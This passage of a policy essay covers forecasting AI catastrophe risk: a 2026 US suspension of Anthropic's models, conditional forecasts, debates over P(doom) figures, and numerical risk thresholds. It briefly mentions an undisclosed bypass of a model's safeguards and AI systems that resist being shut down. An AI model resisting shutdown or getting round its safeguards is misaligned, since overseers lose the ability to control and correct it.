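AI companies and governments already act on signs of danger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because of the model's hacking ability. On June 9, as DW reports, the company released two newer models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organizations. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

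The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a later statement in which Anthropic said researchers at Amazon had discovered the bypass. Anthropic argued that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

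The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration.

LEAP had just asked its panel about such restrictions, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order came two days after the survey closed and did not count as such a restriction, because the models had already been released. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and so expected governments to act early. Others expected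 governments to act late because they thought voluntary restraint by companies made government action less necessary.

Precautions like these also prevent the outcomes that would have tested a forecast. Suppose one forecaster thought that giving everyone access to Mythos Preview for a year carried a 30% risk of a major cyberattack, and another thought 1%. If Anthropic had given everyone access and no attack had followed, the result would have favored the second forecaster by about 1.4 to 1. Now suppose both agree that restricting access removes 95% of the risk. A year without an attack then favors the second by only 1.015 to 1, and it would take about 24 such years to learn as much as from one year of open access. The forecasters could still disagree about whether the restriction had worked or been unnecessary.

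The record of harm also becomes less representative, because companies and governments restrict the models they consider most dangerous. The models with the longest public record will tend to be those that seemed safer, and a tail fitted to their incidents could be too thin for the restricted models.

Anthropic's comparison with other public models suggests a way to fill in some of the missing evidence. If an equally capable model stays on the market, we can estimate from its record what the restricted model would have done. But then the restriction can't have reduced the risk much, because attackers could use the other model instead.

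Restrictions could also change the shape of the tail. Some of LEAP's forecasters expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster kills a tenth of humanity. If they are right, very large disasters will be rarer than a curve fitted to the smaller ones would suggest. That depends on people having time to respond, and optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress would give them less time.

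### Forecasts that assume a policy

A common remedy for this feedback is to forecast the risk under each possible policy. The baseline Ezell and colleagues propose is such a conditional forecast. In the first example, an analyst could publish a risk of 20% with no precautions and 2.7% with strong ones. Both figures stay correct when readers react, because the reaction only determines which one applies. But events can test only the forecast for the policy people chose.

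The more serious weakness is that governments choose policies in response to signs of danger. Suppose that one in five new AI models is dangerous and that restricting a model always cuts its risk of causing a catastrophe by 80%.

| | Dangerous models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if unrestricted | 10% | 0.1% |
| Risk if restricted | 2% | 0.02% |
| Share that the government restricts | 90% | 10% |

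Since the government mostly restricts the right models, 69% of the restricted ones are dangerous, compared with 3% of the rest. A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore give a 1.4% risk of catastrophe for a model if the government restricts it and 0.37% if it doesn't. Restrictions reduce the risk for every model, but in these forecasts they appear to make a catastrophe almost four times as likely.

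The forecaster has answered a different question from the one the government needs to ask. Restricting every model would make the average risk 0.42%, and restricting none would make it 2.1%. Statisticians write P(catastrophe | restriction) for the risk among models that happen to be restricted, and P(catastrophe | do(restriction)) for the risk if someone imposes a restriction regardless of the signs. Perdomo and colleagues' theory uses the second kind, because it concerns what happens when someone deploys a given predictive model. A government that relied on the first kind might lift its restrictions, which would raise the average risk from 0.63% under its present policy to 2.1%.

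Forecasters can correct for this by conditioning on the signs of danger as well as on the policy. Separate forecasts for dangerous models and for the others would show the true fivefold reduction. But outsiders often don't know what signs a government has seen. Even Anthropic received no details of the concern behind the June order, so an outside forecaster could hardly have taken it into account. Brown and Cox raise much the same difficulty about attackers who know more than the analysts.

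Organizers could instead ask forecasters to assume that the government picks the models to restrict by lottery. That is the right question, but nobody could check the answers against an outcome, because no government will draw lots over a model it considers dangerous. A developer could randomize smaller decisions, such as which customers get a new model first, and compare misuse between the groups. The trial would measure the effect on minor misuse, but someone would still have to extrapolate to a catastrophe. It could also overstate the benefit of a restriction, because people who lose access to one model may do the same damage with another company's.

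## Whether uncertain probabilities should guide AI policy

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Lawmakers now have to decide how much weight to give such numbers when choosing between AI policies.

### The case against using the numbers

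In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should give these probabilities no weight. In their view, a government should not restrict people because of a disputed belief that they could reasonably reject. An official who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain where it came from, especially if most of the burden falls on a few people. For example, a ban on openly releasing AI models would hurt the people and companies that use them.

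Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability can come only from the frequency of similar events, a theory of how the event comes about, or someone's judgment. They argue that none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI, so policymakers should not rely on such numbers. They don't object to the forecasts as research or as a help to private companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a reasonable principle, but it applies to permission as well as to restriction. A government that lets companies build a dangerous system exposes people to a risk that they could reasonably refuse. Drug regulators, for example, keep a new medicine off the market until the manufacturer shows that it is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and for that reason their essay omits the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk.

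Probability estimates are more reliable when they are based on past frequencies. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers an insurer looks at, which is good enough for setting premiums. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's estimates from such comparisons ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which is far too wide for a cost-benefit analysis, although even 1 in 10,000 would mean 800,000 expected deaths.

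Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, these estimates have no bearing on loss of control.

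The remaining source of probabilities is judgment, and in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction through AI anywhere from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record can't identify the best of these forecasters, because scoring rules barely penalize overestimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probabilities, one who always reports them exactly and one who does the same but never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first scores better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

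Those enormous numbers come from assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck on ordinary questions outweighs the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either scoring rule. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%, and an organizer who could identify them would need only those. Scoring can therefore detect overestimates of rare events. But a thousand questions about floods and plane crashes would be weak evidence of how well someone judges AI, so the lack of similar events is a much better argument than the scoring one.

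Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasters toward high answers. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%, will score best by answering about 1%, the mean. They suggest that the median, 0.01%, might be closer to that person's true belief. As with the scenario models, though, a decision about precautions should use the mean.

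They advise rejecting restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and adopting policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied below the essay that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to be helpful if the risk is high. Both points are fair. Doubts about the forecasts don't by themselves support a low estimate, and the claim that restrictions would backfire is also an unquantified judgment about probabilities.

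The economist Tim Harford makes a different objection in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He argues that people make forecasts to start conversations, attract attention and build reputations as well as to guide decisions, and that even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. His example is a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfect, but the planners hadn't seriously considered whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knows the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2% still doesn't know whether to protect laboratories from thieves or prepare for systems that resist being shut down. That is a good reason to publish scenarios as well as a probability, but not to leave the probability out.

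People also lose track of a probability's conditions, such as its time frame, as they repeat it. Hubinger's 10% estimate covered the next decade, but Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), an attack on such figures, describes it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. The shorter period more than doubles the implied annual risk.

### What a rough number is good for

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told 80,000 Hours that people who debate these risks already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Participants in congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly anyone gives a starting figure. Once a panel's forecasts are public, people can explain why they are more or less worried than the panel, even if the panel is wrong. Karger compares this to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked inflation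 expectations since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect because official statistics soon show whether an inflation forecast was right.

Karger also concedes that policymakers find it easier to act on analysts' explanations of the mechanisms than on a crowd's number alone.

Refusing to act also implies something about the risk. If a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a disaster by Δ, and the disaster would do damage L, then refusing the precaution because of its cost makes sense only if

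Δ × L < C

Suppose a government refuses to spend $100 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of human extinction. If it values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, far less than US regulators do, refusing makes sense only if the risk is below 1 in 40,000. Officials might answer that they doubt the measure would halve the risk, which is often a better objection than disputing the risk itself. This calculation makes it easier to see which objection they are making.

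The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He recently agreed to advise an institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. If their work lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than eight million lives on average. That is a strong reason to try, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumed 0.1-point reduction, and nobody knows how much mathematicians can achieve.

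Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, so he sorts the arguments into layers, starting with those that come to mind at once, then the common replies, then the replies to those, and so on. Until recently he dismissed the danger with arguments from the first layer, such as that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. Working through the layers doesn't produce a probability, but someone whose only reasons for a figure near zero or near 100% have well-known answers should no longer be confident in that figure. Policymakers who have ruled out both extremes already know that the danger deserves some attention and that catastrophe isn't inevitable.

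Others argue for precaution without relying on a precise figure. In a TIME essay reported by *Media Monitor* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at roughly 50% but claims no precision. He argues for acting now because the basic disputes about AI safety won't be settled until it is too late to change course. That reasoning would also support acting if the chance were 5%, so it depends little on the 50% estimate.

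*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* presents a more modest version of the argument, which requires only a 1% chance that within a decade we develop technology we can't be confident of surviving. A commenter quoted in *the basic argument for ai safety* rejects even that, arguing that current language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires. AI progress in 2026 has made that objection much weaker. Still, the chance of extinction would be lower than 1%, because we might survive the technology. If it had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the risk would be 0.1%, which easily justifies research but not necessarily a halt to AI development.

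### Acting on a range

An analyst who can't defend a 2% probability of catastrophe can use a range instead, such as 0.1% to 10%, and look for policies that do acceptably well throughout it. In the invented example below, a catastrophe costs 10,000 units. Safety rules cost 5 units and cut the risk by 30%, while a long pause in AI development costs 200 units and cuts it by 80%. The table gives the expected total cost, including that of the policy.

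| Risk if nobody acts | No action | Safety rules | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 12 | 202 |
| 2% | 200 | 145 | 240 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 705 | 400 |

Doing nothing is cheapest if the risk is below about 0.17%, a pause is cheapest above 3.9%, and the safety rules are cheapest in between. A government confident that the risk is between 0.2% and 3.9% can therefore choose the rules without settling on a single estimate.

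If the government uses the full range of probabilities, it needs a way to choose between policies that are each best in a different part of that range. It could prepare for the worst case, a 10% risk, and choose the pause. Or it could minimize its greatest possible regret, where regret is how much more a policy costs than the best alternative. The greatest regret is 192 units for the pause, 305 for the rules and 600 for no action, so the government would again choose the pause. But if the range ended at 5% instead of 10%, the greatest regret for the rules would fall to 55, and they would be the better choice. Both methods avoid relying on a single probability, but they depend on the ends of the range, which are just as hard to justify.

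Narayanan and Kapoor would exclude even the safety rules in this example, because the rules cost 5 units and would achieve nothing if there were no risk. Some real policies would pass their test, such as better protection against hackers, which is useful to an AI company whether or not its models could cause a catastrophe. But a government that adopted only such policies would reject the safety rules even at a risk of 10%, when the rules would save 295 units.

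### When the loss could be ruin

Nassim Taleb, who worked with Cirillo on the tails of wars and epidemics, thinks that cost-benefit analysis is unsuitable for some dangers. In 2014 he and four colleagues argued that society can weigh a local harm, even a large one, against its benefits, but should not accept any avoidable risk of a harm that could spread everywhere and never be undone. They put nuclear accidents in the first group and genetically modified crops in the second. They reasoned that a small risk of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of ruin would be 63% after a hundred generations. Taleb and his colleagues would therefore make the people who introduce a technology with a risk of ruin prove that it is safe.

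That calculation assumes the risk stays the same from one generation to the next. If each generation were half as risky as the one before, starting at 1%, the total risk could never exceed 2%. Precaution can also lead to ruin. A pause might let a less careful developer take the lead, or delay a defense against an engineered pandemic. If both choices could lead to ruin, choosing between them still requires comparing their probabilities.

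The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis itself can break down when the tail is heavy. His "dismal theorem" was about climate change, and a simplified version shows how it works. Let c be people's future consumption as a fraction of today's, and suppose the chance that it ends up below any given c is c^k. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c. With η = 2, a person with half the consumption values it four times as much. The number of dollars that society should give up today for one guaranteed extra dollar in the future, ignoring interest, is then the average of c^(−η):

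k/(k − η) if k is larger than η, and infinity otherwise

With η = 2, the answer is $3 for k = 3 and $21 for k = 2.1. At k = 2 or below, it is infinite, so society should sacrifice almost everything it has today to protect the future. In extreme value theory, 1/c has a tail with ξ = 1/k, so the answer becomes infinite once ξ reaches 0.5. Weitzman argued that scarce data produce tails this heavy, because an analyst who doesn't know how widely outcomes vary has to allow for very wide variation.

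William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would give up nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of total loss, and nobody behaves like that. Nordhaus also argued that society can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens. That would be harder with AI if progress is very fast.

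The result becomes finite if consumption can't fall below some minimum, but it then depends on that minimum, and no data could show which minimum is right. With k = 1, the result is about $2,000 if the minimum is a thousandth of today's consumption and about $2 million if it is a millionth.

The theorem is useless for setting priorities when applied to extinction. Consumption would be zero, so any probability of extinction, whether 10% or 1 in a trillion, gives an infinite expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to treating extinction as an unlimited loss. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. These objections do not undermine Weitzman's more modest point that an analysis that leaves out a heavy tail can miss most of the expected loss.

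### Numerical limits on AI risk

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set numerical limits on risk even though their estimates are uncertain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a cautious version of this for AI. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Thresholds can instead be set on capabilities, such as the ability to help someone obtain a biological weapon, or on the amount of computation used in training. Nobody can reliably estimate risk, which is the quantity that matters, while computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

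Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to first decide how much risk is acceptable. The companies would then use scenario models to work out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit without further safeguards, and base their decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. The risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

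A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors could each estimate one step of an attack, which would make it harder to manipulate the overall estimate. Dividing the work this way would also make it harder to account for causes that the steps share.

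There is no obvious risk threshold to copy from other industries. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. LEAP's 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is about 1 in 12,000 a year for each person, if the catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity. That risk is just tolerable by the nuclear standard, but a forecast of 2.5% would make it unacceptable. No forecast of AI risk is precise enough to distinguish 2% from 2.5%.

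Regulators also have to specify what the limit covers. If twenty models each carried a risk just below a limit of 0.1% a year, the total risk could be almost 2% a year. Regulators could limit only the risk that a new model adds, but a company might then argue that its model adds little because competitors' models are already dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

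### What the rules of 2026 require

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. This approach shows that harm is possible but often leaves out how many attackers there are and how well society can defend itself.

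*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds of three leading companies. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold for models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a figure. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold, although the company still tests for cyberattack abilities. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it attaches no probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 10% on that criterion.

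California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, but neither law gives a probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes SB 53 as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds, but the developers choose those thresholds themselves. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify the general-purpose models that need extra scrutiny. The accompanying 2025 code of practice asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and lets them decide whether to add probability estimates.

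Vague wording is hard to enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. This phrase identifies the right worry but doesn't specify how much help is too much. Anterola and colleagues tried to replace such phrases with expected annual harm. For cyberattacks they could only use illustrative values, because even estimates of worldwide cybercrime damage without AI range from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If AI raised that damage by 5%, the added harm would be between $5 billion and $50 billion a year. For biological weapons they found too little evidence to give any number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching for a break in the trend of AI progress instead of estimating harm.

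### Which limits a regulator could check

A regulator could check a limit on the probability that a single output is harmful. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 on an agreed set of questions, about 3,000 answers with none harmful would show compliance with 95% confidence. The regulator would have to decide in advance whether the upper or lower confidence bound must meet the limit. After only 1,000 answers with none harmful, the system would fail if judged by the upper bound of 0.3% but pass if judged by the lower bound of zero. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) discusses this choice and adds that the same system can seem safe or dangerous depending on whether the probability refers to one interaction or a whole year.

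For events that kill more than 50 people, the record could be enough to show a violation of the limit but not to confirm compliance. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of such an event each year. If such events occurred in two of the first three years, that would be strong evidence that the true risk was higher, because at 1% a year this would happen only about 3 times in 10,000. By the rule of three, confirming compliance with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an event.

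A regulator could not wait for an AI catastrophe to provide evidence, so it would have to review the developer's argument and test the parts that can fail safely. Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators might also have to produce their own risk estimates to check the companies' figures. If the limit is on the risk of human extinction, a regulator could in practice enforce only the capability tests and safeguards derived from it.
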